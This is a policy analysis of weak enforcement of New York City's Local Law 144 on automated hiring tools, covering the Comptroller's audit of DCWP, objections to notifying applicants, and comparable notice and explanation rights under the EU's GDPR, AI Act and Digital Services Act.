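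The published audits probably give too favourable a picture. In Wright and colleagues' sample, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Employers with worse results have a reason not to publish them, and Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider breaking Local Law 144 less risky than giving evidence to people who might sue. At the maximum daily fine, a single violation that lasted all year would cost about $550,000, and only if the city discovered it.

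### An enforcement system that waits for complaints

In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP received only two complaints about hiring software in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Better call handling would help, but people complain only if they already suspect that an employer used software without disclosing it.

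DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including issues with the auditor's independence, the data and the publication of results. Researchers already knew that all 32 companies had published audits, so these reviews can't be used to estimate how many employers that published no audit broke the rules.

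DCWP's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had told the city council about some of the difficulties months earlier. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), she said the agency wasn't an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed.

After the audit, DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, more technical help and closer checks of published audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, arguing that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. That is a weak argument, because complaints would be rare whether employers were obeying the law or hiding their software.

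The agency has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who took office early in 2026. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. The same investigators also handle pricing and subscriptions, so it is too early to tell how much of this effort will go into hiring software.

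A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office within DCWP, with its own complaint website. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and hiring, but gives private employers no new duties.

### Objections to telling applicants more

Employers complained early on that they couldn't tell what the law required. The city received so many comments on its draft rules that it postponed enforcement from January 2023 to April and then to July, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Clearer rules could have covered either more or less software. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying helped shape the definition employers now use to decide whether the law applies to them. Goldberg Segalla, another law firm, notes that a state-level attempt to build on the city's law failed.

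Companies that hire across the country also face different rules in each place. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two recent examples. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify employees when using AI for certain employment purposes, but the state has postponed the rules on how to notify them. The draft rules would have required much more than a sentence saying that the employer uses AI. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices that name the software, its purpose, and the kinds and sources of personal data it analyses. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to tell rejected applicants the main reasons they were rejected.

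It is easier for an employer to tell applicants that software scored them than to explain the score. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't adequately explain. An employer that bought its software from another company may know only the score. A detailed explanation could also help applicants tailor their CVs to the software. These are arguments against publishing the full scoring method, but they don't justify hiding that software scored someone.

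A stronger objection to relying on notices is that applicants may not be able to do much with them. Consumer Reports concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. People who need work will seldom abandon an application because software will read it, especially if competing employers use similar products without saying so. The two complaints to DCWP don't show what people would do with a clear notice, since so few received one. A notice would be most useful to applicants with a particular reason to object, such as a disability that affects how they speak in a recorded interview.

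Wright and colleagues propose covering software according to what it does, so a program that ranks applicants would need an audit however much weight the employer says it gives the ranking. They also want employers to submit audits to a central database. These changes would make violations much easier to spot, because an investigator would only have to establish that an employer used the program and then check the database for its audit.

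### Notice and explanation in the EU

Applicants in the EU have more ways to find out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives them several rights, and the AI Act adds others.

| Provision | What it gives an applicant | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Notice of fully automated decisions, with meaningful information about the logic and consequences | Weaker duties if a person makes the decision |
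| GDPR, Article 15 | On request, a copy of their personal data and the same information about automated decisions | The applicant has to ask |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from fully automated decisions with serious effects, or human review where the law allows such decisions | Doesn't apply if a person really decides |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Notice that a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
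| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Covers only certain decisions with serious effects |

Article 15 is the most useful to a rejected applicant because a score attached to someone's name is personal data, even if a recruiter made the final choice. The workers suing Eightfold in the United States object that they couldn't see or correct the reports about them. An applicant in the EU can ask an employer for such a report, but the employer may withhold parts to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy, and the applicant depends on the employer to answer honestly and completely.

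Like New York's definition, the limit to fully automated decisions lets an employer avoid the rule by having a recruiter approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to hiring software.

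Article 26(11) of the AI Act goes further because it also covers software that only assists a person. Suppliers can argue that a tool does too little to count as high-risk, but not if it profiles people, which includes scoring applicants on how well they suit a job. Employers in the EU will therefore have less room than those in New York to decide that the duty doesn't apply to them.

That duty hasn't started yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the EU postponed the obligations in the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used in areas such as employment. These include technical requirements for suppliers and, in Article 26, duties for employers who use the software. Systems already on the market by the new date can stay exempt until their design changes significantly, so some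 applicants may still receive no notice in 2028.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement doesn't directly delay it. But it gives a right to an explanation only when the system is high-risk, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. An employer could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. The GDPR gives applicants a firmer basis for requesting an explanation before then.

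### Ranked feeds

Social media users are also subject to automated decisions about which posts they see. They can't tell from a post why the software chose it, and they see no sign of the posts it ranked too low to appear.

Many people in the small Facebook study didn't know that software ranked their feed, and the Reddit users rarely named a post's position as a reason for their choices. A notice could correct the Facebook users' mistake, but people who know that software ranks a feed can still miss its effect on a particular choice.

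The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria they use to rank content in their terms and conditions, where few people will read them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling. Users can learn more from this option than from the explanation, because they can switch between versions and see which posts change. A rejected job applicant can't repeat the application without the software and compare the results.
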